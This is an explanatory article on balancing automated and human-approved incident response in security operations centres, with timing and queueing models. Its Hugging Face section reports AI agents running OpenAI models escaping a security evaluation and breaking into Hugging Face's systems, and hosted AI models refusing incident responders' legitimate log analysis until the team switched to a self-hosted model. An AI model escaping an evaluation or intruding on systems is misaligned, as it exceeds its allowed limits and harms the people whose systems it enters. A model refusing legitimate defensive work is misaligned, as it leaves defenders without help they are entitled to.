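# The autonomy dilemma in AI security: can hybrid human-AI control respond fast and keep decisions governed?

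## What the autonomy dilemma is

The autonomy dilemma in AI security is a conflict between speed and authority in the defence of computer systems. Attacks can now spread faster than a person can approve a response, so a defence that waits for approval may act too late. A defence that acts alone can cut off legitimate users, possibly without anyone having decided that it should. Hybrid control is a proposed solution in which machines make some response decisions and people make others, under a stated rule.

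The phrase has no clear inventor, and the problem is older than the current generation of AI. In *Security Orchestration and Incident Response*, Schneier (2017) objected to companies' promises to replace incident responders with computers, arguing that an organisation can automate only what it is certain about and that attacks are full of uncertainty. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) argued that the defending system needs considerable autonomy because some attacks run too fast for a person to approve each response, and a few run too fast for a person even to supervise. Both points still hold, but the technology has changed. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, people made these decisions until a few years ago because no machine could, but leaving them to people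 is now a choice.

### From alert to containment

Suppose that at two in the morning a company's file server starts sending several gigabytes of data to an address it has never contacted. Monitoring software detects this unusual behaviour and alerts the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

An analyst there begins with triage, sorting alerts into those to close, those to investigate and those to act on. For this alert, the analyst would check which account started the transfer, whether the address belongs to a supplier, and whether anyone had scheduled a backup. If the answers look suspicious, the analyst escalates the alert. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes a staffing model in which first-tier analysts do the triage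 and second-tier analysts investigate and choose the response.

A response action is a change defenders make to their own organisation's systems because of an alert, such as blocking an address, resetting a password or withdrawing someone's access. Containment is a response action that stops an attack from spreading, typically by isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. Here the second-tier analyst would isolate the file server.

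All of this takes time, and the server keeps sending data meanwhile. The journalist David Geer imagines a similar theft in AFCEA's *The Intent Architect* (2026), in which an overloaded analyst spends twenty minutes on triage and the data is gone by the end. The twenty minutes are illustrative, not measured, but they show why delay matters, since isolating the server afterward does not recover the data. The damage window is the time between the first detectable sign of an attack and the harm that the response should prevent. In Geer's example, it closed before the analyst had finished triage.

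Now suppose that software isolates the server without asking, and that the transfer was the company's own. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe such a mistake. An automated agent sees a mass renaming of files on a critical server, which looks like ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. The agent isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes the account the service runs under. But the renaming was part of a bulk migration that the company had approved, and a service that customers rely on goes down. This is wrongful containment, which means containment applied to a legitimate user, machine or service. The agent had read the file activity correctly but did not have the company's schedule of planned changes.

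How sure the machine should be before it acts depends on how the two losses compare. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real theft, L the loss that isolation would prevent, and D the loss from disrupting a healthy server. Isolating the server is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, or p > D / (L + D). If L is ten times D, the threshold is one in eleven, about 9 per cent. Among alerts exactly at that threshold, the company will isolate ten healthy servers for every theft it stops, which it may be willing to do. Traffic data can't determine the threshold alone, because somebody has to put values on L and D. Booker and Musman's system takes preferences of this kind from its human users.

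### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the software needs that person's approval before each action. For example, the software recommends isolating a file server, and the server stays connected until an analyst agrees. A person is *on the loop* when the software acts within set limits while the person watches and can stop or reverse it. In this case, the server goes offline at once, and the analyst can reconnect it. A person is *out of the loop* when the software acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all.

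Human approval still seems to be the normal arrangement. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells automated response tools, 70 per cent of security professionals said AI in their SOC could act with human approval, and only 14 per cent said it could take some remedial actions independently.

Mohsin and colleagues adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a finer, five-level scale for SOCs. The last column of the table below applies the three definitions just given to these levels.

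| Level | What the machine does | Example | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Analysts read raw logs and isolate computers by hand | Does everything |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | An analyst reviews the most severe alerts and approves a password reset | In the loop |
| 2 | Prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | The isolation procedure starts automatically but pauses before cutting off a critical server | In the loop for critical actions |
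| 3 | Carries out defined tasks and calls an analyst for exceptions | The system deletes fraudulent emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected computers | On the loop |
| 4 | Manages the response from end to end | The system contains ransomware, starts recovery and updates its own detection models | Out of the loop, apart from periodic audits |

For the leaking file server, the important change is from Level 2 to Level 3. If the server counts as critical, a Level 2 system waits while the data leaves, but a Level 3 system with authority over the server cuts it off.

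The scale also has a formula behind it. Mohsin and colleagues score autonomy, A, between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. With weights of 0.5, complexity of 0.4, risk of 0.8 and trust of 0.5, autonomy is 0.7, which is Level 3. If trust rises to 1, autonomy also becomes 1, however risky the task. The formula has no term for time, so an alert that leaves one minute for a response can get the same score as one that leaves a week. Human involvement is defined as 1 − A, so a machine that acts alone within tight limits set in advance by a named manager scores no more human involvement than a machine that nobody authorised. This is a serious omission, because the debate over the autonomy dilemma is mostly about the difference between those two machines.

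Authors also apply the phrase "in the loop" to different levels. Mohsin and colleagues put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of Level 3 but describe analysts there as supervising from on the loop, a term they elsewhere apply to both Levels 2 and 3. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) uses a rival six-level scale and defines the phrase even more broadly, counting a human as in the loop if a person could veto the machine at any point or carries out a review later.

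In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, most of them in senior management, using a scale that separates approval from veto. Its steps are decision support, human approval, human veto, acting and then informing people, and full automation. The experts struggled to find tasks that suited the veto step. They said a person should approve isolating systems in a major incident, but they were also willing to let a machine act first and report afterwards when time was short or the action was easy to undo. Isolating the leaking file server fits both descriptions, which is probably why the case is so hard.

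Because the meanings of these labels vary so much, it is safer to ask only whether the action waits for a person. Below, "in the loop" always means that the action waits for a person.

### Two readings of "governed"

Hybrid control is meant to respond quickly while keeping decisions governed. A decision is governed when a named person has granted the authority for it, that authority has stated limits, the reasons for the decision are recorded, and people can stop the action and review it. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* puts much of this into a written authorisation policy for AI workers, in which a leader decides what the software may read, send or delete, who is accountable for that decision, and what would prompt a review of it.

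The definition leaves open when the person has to decide. On a strict reading, a person decides each case, for example by looking at a particular server and ordering it isolated. On a broader reading, a person sets the machine's authority and limits, possibly months earlier, and can stop and review what it does, even if nobody has looked at that server. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, find that the main international frameworks for trustworthy AI generally assume the strict arrangement, with human judgement present at the moment of action. Machine-speed defence shifts authority to the earlier stage of system design, and they call the resulting mismatch a "governance latency gap".

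The choice of reading can settle the whole question before anyone collects evidence. A response comes in time only if

detection time + review time + action time ≤ damage window

On the strict reading, human review is always part of that sum. Better software can shrink the first and third terms, but if review alone takes longer than the damage window, no hybrid system can be both timely and governed. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) draws this conclusion for an intruder who moves to the next machine in 27 seconds, and calls human intervention in that time an "architectural impossibility". The strict reading therefore makes the hybrid claim false by definition for any attack that outpaces review. The broader reading leaves review out of the sum because it happened in advance. Part of the dispute about hybrid control is therefore about what "governed" means.

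The migration case gives a real argument for the strict reading. A manager who writes limits in March cannot know about a migration that another team will schedule for October, but an analyst on duty that night could phone and ask. Rules written in advance lack facts that a person judging the particular case can take into account, which was also Schneier's worry about automating under uncertainty.

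However, the strict reading rules out actions that very few people would object to. In an example from Yazdinejad and colleagues, an electricity grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures. If governance rules forbid that, engineers will probably build an ungoverned automatic response anyway.

The broader reading has the opposite weakness, because it can become so easy to satisfy that it means nothing. If any signature will do, a manager who once clicked through a vendor's default settings has "authorised" everything the product does from then on. Kang and colleagues try to prevent this by asking whether each action fell inside the authorised limits, whether a qualified person could have intervened in time, whether the team had rehearsed undoing it, and whether there is enough evidence to reconstruct who was responsible. In their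 illustrative audit of the migration case, the wrongful isolation passes on evidence, human override and recovery, but fails because the authorised limits took no account of the migration. An audit on the broader reading can therefore find fault with an action even when people were able to stop and undo it. This makes the standard usable, though keeping it up to date is demanding.

### The hybrid claim, in a form that evidence could refute

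*Self-Healing by design* (2026) offers a simple picture of hybrid control, borrowed from the psychology of fast and slow thinking. The SOC is the slow loop, which reasons step by step over a great deal of data. Beside it runs a fast loop that reacts automatically to a trigger. The picture explains where the speed comes from, but a reflex needs nobody's permission and an automated defence does. The hybrid claim has to cover that as well. It holds that a single arrangement can meet these conditions together:

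- Containment comes before the damage window closes.
- Wrongful containment stays at a level that the organisation has agreed in advance to tolerate.
- Every action traces back to real human authority.

Meeting all the conditions at once is hard. A SOC that approves every action by hand may do well on the second and third conditions but act too late to save the data. Software that isolates any server at the first suspicion will act in time, and a director may even have signed the policy, but customers will keep losing service.

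An outsider could check whether each condition has failed. Timestamps from incidents and exercises show whether containment came before the harm. The number of wrongful containments is a useful test only if the organisation set a maximum beforehand, because almost any number can seem tolerable afterwards. For the third condition, an auditor can pick a logged action at random and ask who authorised it, within what limits, and whether that person knew enough to refuse.

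Writers on the dilemma take roughly four positions. Geer, in the AFCEA essay, would remove people from tactical decisions and have them command through "strategic intent". Steve Durbin, who heads the Information Security Forum, an association of large companies, would keep people deciding. SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* recommends a human in the loop as the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would move the human decision earlier, to an accountable person who sets an action envelope, which defines what the machine may do without asking and within what limits. A commentary in SecurityBrief Asia rejects the premise about speed, arguing that fragmented tools and poor visibility often hold defenders back more than human reaction time does.

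The last position has some scholarly support. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that cyber operations as a whole can run much more slowly than their fastest steps suggest, because people and bureaucracies have to work through operational and strategic questions. This is a good reason to doubt that every alert requires a fast response, but it doesn't help the analyst with the file server, because one of the fast steps is already under way there.

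The other three positions differ less than their slogans do. Geer's software isolates a machine because a commander authorised it to do so beforehand, which is very close to Ghanem's envelope. Durbin insists on human control but accepts automated containment in the first few seconds of an attack, provided that the system hands over to people when its confidence drops or the stakes rise. All three would probably let a machine disconnect the file server at two in the morning, but they would disagree about how much more it may do before a person is available to decide.

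## How much time an attack leaves for a response

Review time, the middle term in the timing rule above, mixes minutes when an analyst is working on an alert with minutes when nobody is. Separating them gives a more useful condition:

detection + triage + waiting + decision + execution ≤ damage window

Detection time runs from the first detectable sign of the attack to the alert. Triage time is how long an analyst spends assessing the alert. Waiting time is any period when nobody is working on the case, for instance because the person who has to decide is asleep. Decision time is how long that person needs to choose a response, and execution time is how long the response needs to take effect.

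### A worked example

Suppose the leaking file server holds a customer database, and the whole database will have leaked 30 minutes after the first unusual transfer. The times below are invented.

| Term | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software compares the traffic with the server's normal behaviour and raises an alert | 5 |
| Triage | A first-tier analyst checks the account, the address and the backup schedule | 12 |
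| Waiting | The on-call second-tier analyst wakes up, finds a laptop and logs in | 34 |
| Decision | The second-tier analyst reads the case and chooses to isolate the server | 6 |
| Execution | The network equipment applies the change | 3 |
| Total | | 60 |

The response comes 30 minutes too late. Waiting is the only stage longer than 30 minutes, so shortening it is the only single change that could save the whole database. If a second-tier analyst on the night shift picked up the case in 4 minutes, the total would fall to 30 minutes and the server would go offline just in time. With a model that cut triage from 12 minutes to 1, the response would still be 19 minutes late. Even if triage, decision and execution took no time, the total would be 39 minutes.

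This calculation assumes that a response is worthless after a deadline, but some harm builds up gradually. If the same database were stolen at a steady rate over three hours, isolating the server after 60 minutes would save two-thirds of the data. The faster triage model, though useless against the fast theft, would raise that to about 73 per cent, which makes it worth buying for the slower one.

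Many companies call in outside specialists for a serious incident, so the wait can also depend on them. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some of these specialists can't keep up with the rise in attacks, although others in the industry disagree. A company that starts looking for help after the alert may therefore wait far longer than 34 minutes.

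Averages are a poor guide to whether a SOC meets the timing condition, because each attack has its own window. Suppose a SOC always responds in 25 minutes, and half of its attacks leave 5 minutes while the other half leave 53. The average window is 29 minutes, which is longer than the response time, but the SOC still responds too late to half of the attacks.

### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figure is for "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the first move to another machine inside it. CrowdStrike (2026), a security software company that tracks criminal groups, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. According to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), attackers were 65 per cent faster than the year before, which implies an average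 of about 48 minutes in 2024.

The 27-second intrusion is a single case, about 64 times faster than the 29-minute average. The argument in *Governing at Machine Speed* against human intervention holds for that case but is much weaker for the average one. Without the 34 minutes of waiting, the response in the worked example takes 26 minutes, so it would finish 3 minutes before the average breakout if the first detectable sign came at the moment of access.

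*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. In some of them, one criminal group broke in and then passed its access to another group, which carried out the ransomware attack or other serious operation. The median time between break-in and hand-off was 22 seconds, down from more than 8 hours in 2022.

Mandiant's 22 seconds is a typical value, whereas CrowdStrike's 27 seconds is a record. But Mandiant's figure applies only to intrusions in which one group breaks in and hands access to another. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that these made up 9 per cent of investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022. The hand-off time fell from hours to seconds largely because groups that once sold access on underground forums now often install their partner's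 malware during the break-in, which removes the sale rather than speeding up the same work.

Neither figure measures how long defenders have to prevent damage. That time can be longer than the breakout time, because an intruder who has reached another machine still has to find something worth stealing or locking, as does a group that has just received access. It can also be shorter, because a break-in may leave no detectable sign for some time.

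The short hand-off makes it dangerous to leave a routine malware alert until morning. A SOC that did this could once count on several hours before a more capable group arrived. Kutscher recommends treating such alerts as warnings of a second intrusion and dealing with them before that group starts work. In the timing condition, this means cutting the waiting time for alerts that look minor.

SecurityBrief US also cites an intrusion from CrowdStrike's report in which data began to leave within four minutes of the first access, a figure closer to actual harm. This is only one case, and it gives the time to the start of the theft rather than its end, but an approval process that takes an hour would be too slow to help.

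While some criminals have become much faster, other intruders have become better at staying hidden. Mandiant's median "dwell time", the time an intruder spends in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

| Measure | Typical figure | Extreme | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds | First access | Intruder moves to another machine |
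| Hand-off time | 22 seconds (median) | – | First access | Another criminal group receives the access |
| Start of data theft | – | Within 4 minutes, in one case | First access | Data begins to leave |
| Dwell time | 14 days (median) | Nearly 400 days, with one type of hidden malware | First access | Someone detects the intrusion |

Saving twenty minutes on approval makes almost no difference when an intrusion goes undetected for two weeks. The speed figures justify faster response only for attacks that defenders can detect early, and even then something other than approval may slow the response.

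### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI's models escaped a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Together they describe a fast attack from the defenders' side in unusual detail.

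Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks them down by day:

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

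About two-thirds of the activity fell on the weekend. The agents spent part of the time on outside systems before entering Hugging Face, which counts roughly two and a half days within its own infrastructure. Early coverage, including Breached.Company's, described a single agent attacking over one weekend. Breached.Company (2026) corrected both points after later investigations.

On Saturday the attacker averaged more than five actions a minute, too many for anyone to judge individually. Most actions in the whole attack failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed actions can help defenders because they may still leave traces, but they also add to the evidence that someone has to interpret. Hugging Face named the volume of evidence as one of the things AI agents had changed.

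According to noze's account of the second report, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. The first report is more flattering. It says that AI-assisted triage separated real signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals exposed the break-in. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late.

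Correlating alerts can raise the estimated chance of an attack to the earlier one-in-eleven threshold for isolating a server, even when no single alert would. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any alert, and three tools each raise an alert that is ten times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. One alert brings the odds to only 1 to 100, so software that scores each alert separately will leave the server connected. Two alerts together bring the odds to 1 to 10, which is a one-in-eleven chance, and all three make them even.

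Multiplying the odds like this assumes that false alarms from the three tools are unrelated. An approved migration could set off all of them at once, and then the combined score would be badly wrong.

The delay at Hugging Face came from correlating signals and escalating them. Neither account blames an analyst for withholding permission to contain the attack. Removing human approval alone would probably have changed little, since software authorized to isolate servers on a critical alert would also have had to wait for an alert to become critical. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* proposes "time to conviction" as the most important measure and focuses on the period after the company's controls began producing signals. This diagnosis fits the case, although Recorded Future has an interest in it because it sells threat intelligence.

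There seems to have been time for a person to act. At 22:43 UTC on Saturday, the attacker gained administrator access across several of the company's internal clusters (groups of servers that work together). The last recovered action came about 39 and a half hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. According to noze's timeline, the attacker removed data on Monday. If someone had understood the alerts on Saturday night and taken an hour to decide, the team could still have cut the connection about a day before the removal began. That would not have prevented all the harm, because the attacker had already taken some credentials (the keys and passwords that open other systems).

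The confirmed damage was less than one might expect from the number of actions. The attacker reached five datasets containing solutions to security challenges. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets its customers use. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials by the time OpenAI got in touch to request it.

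Hugging Face closed the flaws the attacker had used, replaced the exposed credentials and changed its alerting. A high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In the worked example, this change would remove most of the 34 minutes of waiting. But it only helps if the signal is rated high-severity, and the rating went wrong in July, so the paging rule depends on the better detection that the company introduced with it.

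Safety filters on commercial AI models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's logs with models hosted by other companies. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, ran it on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

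The refusals seem to have affected the investigation more than the initial containment. That can still affect the response, because defenders who don't know which credentials an attacker has taken can't be sure they have closed every way back in. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials and attack data inside the organisation.

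### Is "machine speed" new?

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins (2026) rejects two claims he attributes to security vendors: that AI has brought attackers up to machine speed, and that only AI can stop them. Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the global WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, begins his argument with the history of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next.

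In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected with the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 1,024 in 85 seconds. Slammer reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Case-by-case human approval was already too slow to stop such an attack in 2003.

Hutchins adds that generative AI is one of the slowest forms of automation. In the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting, he writes, WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems. He thinks most criminals have little reason to build attacks with AI when they can buy ready-made criminal services. He also thinks publicity makes AI attacks look more common than they are. His example is PromptLock, a university research project that the press called the first AI-powered ransomware, although nobody had used it in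 a real attack.

He recommends prevention, using established defences that don't depend on AI. Prevention affects a different part of the timing condition from fast response. Slammer can't infect a machine without the flaw it exploited, however slow the response. Dividing a network into sections that don't trust each other can also lengthen the damage window, because an intruder must get through more barriers to reach anything valuable. Neither measure requires a machine to make a disputed decision.

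Much of the evidence from 2026 supports him. On 24 November the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also described the attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier.

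Based on Mandiant's investigations, Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. At Hugging Face, the most serious step exploited a years-old configuration mistake that gave one account far too much access. Fixing that mistake in advance would have helped more than responding a few minutes faster.

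The same NCSC statement gives less support to Hutchins's claim that little has changed. He published on 3 September, and the rise that the agency describes began that month. In the agency's view, attackers had become able to work more quickly and persistently at low cost. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A weakness that was tolerable when finding it took a skilled person a week is much more dangerous when a cheap program can look for it everywhere.

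An AI agent works more slowly than the Slammer worm did, but it can try something else when an attempt fails. Slammer spread very quickly but could do only what its author had written, so a single patch stopped it. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent took 90 minutes to find a way in. The attacker had given it only rudimentary instructions and had not told it which services to examine or how.

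Prevention also has gaps. According to Kutscher, the first attack on a flaw comes an average of seven days before the patch is released. The agents in the July intrusion also used previously unknown flaws, although noze considers ordinary misconfigurations more important to the outcome. Good network design can limit what an intruder does after exploiting an unknown flaw, but someone still has to notice the intruder and respond.

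WannaCry shows that even a late response can be valuable. By Hutchins's figures, it reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because its built-in kill switch stopped it from locking files on the rest. Prevention had failed on all of these computers, but the response, which involved no AI, came in time for the great majority.

Newer evidence makes it risky to rely on "nothing novel" for long. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had broken into the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that nobody had planted a flaw in the network for them to find. The main advice to organisations was still to prevent attacks by exposing less to the internet and installing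 patches within hours.

Like Hutchins, the NCSC's David Chismon has doubts about AI defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he warned in September that automated AI defence was not yet ready to rely on. He argued that an attacker's program can detect when a break-in has worked, but a defensive program often has no such clear sign of success, and its mistakes can disable the systems it is protecting. The NCSC is nevertheless building its own AI defence programme, Cyber Shield.

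Hutchins is right that machine-speed attacks are not new and that prevention is the best answer to the fastest ones. His history also shows that the timing problem does not depend on AI. When prevention fails against an attack as fast as Slammer, a response that waits for a person will be too late. This is true whether the automatic alternative is an AI agent or a simple rule.

### When damage comes before detection

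Automatic response also has a limit, because it cannot begin until something detects the attack. Hybrid control can divide triage, decision and execution between people and machines and reduce waiting almost to nothing, but it cannot recover the time lost before detection. In the intrusion where data began to leave within four minutes of the first access, a monitoring system that took five minutes to raise an alert would have been too late to prevent the start of the theft, even if isolation were instantaneous.

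Sometimes the damage is the first detectable sign, which makes the damage window zero. In other cases, earlier signs exist but nobody collects them. Kutscher describes spies who hide in routers and similar equipment that usually lacks monitoring software. Some stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time these organisations discover the intrusion, they may be unable to find out how it began, and it is too late to prevent the theft of what the spies have already taken.

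Late detection is also common. In 48 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from an outside source. Containment could still have protected whatever the intruder had not yet reached. But hybrid control cannot prevent harm that occurs before detection, regardless of who has authority to act or how quickly they can use it.

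## What happens when a person must approve every action

After software detects an attack, defenders can still lose time deciding how to respond. If a SOC requires a person to approve every action, an affected machine stays connected until someone approves the request to contain it.

### The path of one request

Suppose the monitoring software asks for permission to isolate the leaking file server.

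| Step | What happens | How AI can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The request joins others waiting for a reviewer | Merges duplicates and moves urgent requests to the front |
| Opening | A reviewer finishes the previous case, or wakes up, and opens this one | Pages the right person, but can't make that person available |
| Context | The reviewer finds out what the server does and whether anyone planned the transfer | Collects most of this in advance |
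| Authority | The reviewer checks whether they may take this server offline | Looks up the rule, but can't grant missing authority |
| Decision | The reviewer weighs a possible theft against an outage | Summarises the evidence, but the reviewer still has to read it and think |
| Execution | The network equipment applies the change | Adds little, because ordinary automation already does this |

The authority step can take the longest. A reviewer who isn't allowed to disconnect a customer database has to pass the request to someone more senior, and it then waits in another queue.

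AI saves the most time on gathering context. ExtraHop (2026), which sells network monitoring software, reports that every stage from detection to response is still 42 to 49 per cent manual, which leaves plenty to automate. One software firm that uses ExtraHop cut triage from nine minutes to under four and a half. A manufacturer cut its investigations of intruders moving between machines from 25 hours to three or four. The vendor chose which customers to publicise, and even the manufacturer's faster investigations take several times longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes.

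Many SOCs have not built these savings into their workflows. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79 per cent of respondents used AI tools but only 36 per cent had made them part of a defined workflow. An analyst who privately asks a chatbot to explain an alert may save a few minutes, but the approval request still goes through the same queue.

### Human speed

The essay in The Cipher Brief describes defence as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known in military theory as the "OODA loop". It argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed if a person must make the decision. An attacker who lets software decide doesn't have this limit. Better tools for analysts bring smaller and smaller gains because the human decision takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

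In the AFCEA essay, Geer writes that most SOCs still require a manual check before an important response such as isolating a server, and that 20 minutes for approval is far too long against an autonomous attacker. The figure is an illustration, like the 20 minutes of triage in his data-theft example. Triage and approval are separate delays, so a SOC that needed 20 minutes for each would take 40 minutes in total.

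"Human speed" includes both the time a case waits for a person and the time that person takes to decide. In the previous section's example, the second-tier analyst took 34 minutes to reach the case and 6 minutes to decide. The Cipher Brief's argument about human decision-making applies only to the 6 minutes, while the 34-minute wait is a staffing problem.

The Cipher Brief's essay also limits its case for autonomy to contests in which a capable attacker moves much faster than a reviewer. It would keep people in charge of most decisions and accepts human approval for routine cyber work. Many attacks leave reviewers more time. Sophos (2026), a security company, reports that intruders take 3.4 hours to reach a network's Active Directory server, which controls who may log in to what. That is about ten times Geer's approval window, although some of it will have passed before anyone detects the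 intruder.

Geer would give machines the 90 per cent of threats that follow known patterns and leave people the 10 per cent that look unusual. The Cipher Brief's essay accepts human control of routine decisions but questions human approval where speed decides the outcome. A new and very fast attack would therefore go to a person under Geer's division and probably to a machine under the Cipher Brief's. Geer departs from his own rule in his data-theft example, where software acts at once against an attacker using an undocumented flaw. That is probably the right choice there, but it means that unfamiliarity alone can't determine which cases go to people.

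### Why requests wait

Queueing theory shows how a short decision can become a long approval. Suppose one reviewer handles six requests an hour on average. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and handling times also vary at random, with many short cases and a few long ones. If λ is the average number of arrivals an hour, the mean time from request to answer, in hours, is

1 / (6 − λ)

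This includes the ten minutes the reviewer spends on an average request. The last column of the table assumes the reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Part spent waiting | Answered within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 57% |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 39% |
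| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 15% |

Detection, triage and execution take 20 of the file server's 30 minutes, leaving 10 for approval. At five requests an hour, the reviewer would answer only about one in seven in time.

At that rate the reviewer has ten free minutes in an average hour, yet requests wait 50 minutes because some arrive close together and the reviewer can't save idle time for busy periods.

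Sending the reviewer fewer cases can therefore save more time than asking the reviewer to hurry. Removing two of the five requests an hour cuts the mean time from 60 minutes to 20, while finishing each request in nine minutes instead of ten cuts it only to 36. To reach 20 minutes by working faster, the reviewer would have to finish each request in seven and a half minutes, which leaves a quarter less time to notice that the transfer was a planned migration.

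Adding staff also works well. Two reviewers sharing the same five requests an hour would answer each in about 12 minutes on average. They could answer quickly because they would be idle more than half the time, though a manager may see that idle time as wasteful.

A cheaper remedy is to let urgent requests interrupt whatever the reviewer is doing. If one of the five requests each hour is urgent, the mean time to decide it falls from 60 minutes to 12, while the mean for the others rises to 72. The software must recognise which request is urgent, and that step went wrong at Hugging Face.

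The model underestimates delays during attacks, because a single intrusion can set off many requests at once. If ten requests an hour arrive for three hours, the reviewer ends up with 12 unanswered requests, or two hours of work, so approval is slowest during the heaviest attacks.

### How a good average hides the worst cases

A SOC can shorten the queue by letting software handle some cases from start to finish. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, give a model of such a system with two paths. Their setting is consumer credit, where AI agents check applicants' identities, settle the straightforward cases and refer the rest to people. In simplified form, the model is

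mean time = automated time + (share sent to review × review wait)

The paper gives the formula without measured values. Suppose the automated part takes 1 minute, the review wait is 60 minutes, and 10 per cent of cases go to review. The mean time is 7 minutes, but nine cases in ten take 1 minute and the rest take 61.

The credit system had a similar split. About four in five applications got an answer the same day, and the rest went to people and took up to a week. Before the agents were introduced, the median wait for all applications was roughly two to three days, so some of the referred applicants may have waited longer than they would have before. An applicant can usually wait a week, but a data leak has to be stopped much sooner.

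Guda and colleagues' formula treats the review wait as fixed, so sending fewer cases to people reduces the number of slow cases but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. The queue model suggests that the wait also gets shorter. Suppose a SOC's software proposes 50 actions an hour and the SOC has the same single reviewer as before. If 10 per cent of actions go to review, the reviewer receives five requests an hour and takes a mean of 60 minutes to answer each, including time in the queue. At 6 per cent, the reviewer receives three requests an hour, the mean time to an answer is 20 minutes, and the mean across all actions falls from 7 minutes to 2.2. At 12 per cent, the reviewer receives six requests an hour, and the queue tends to grow without limit.

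A SOC with a 7-minute mean can still miss a 30-minute damage window on its most valuable machines. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the 90 automated ones are laptops holding data worth $1,000 each, and the 10 reviewed ones are servers holding data worth $100,000 each. With a 30-minute window for all of them, the reviewed responses come too late, and the SOC saves 90 per cent of the machines but only about 8 per cent of the data's value.

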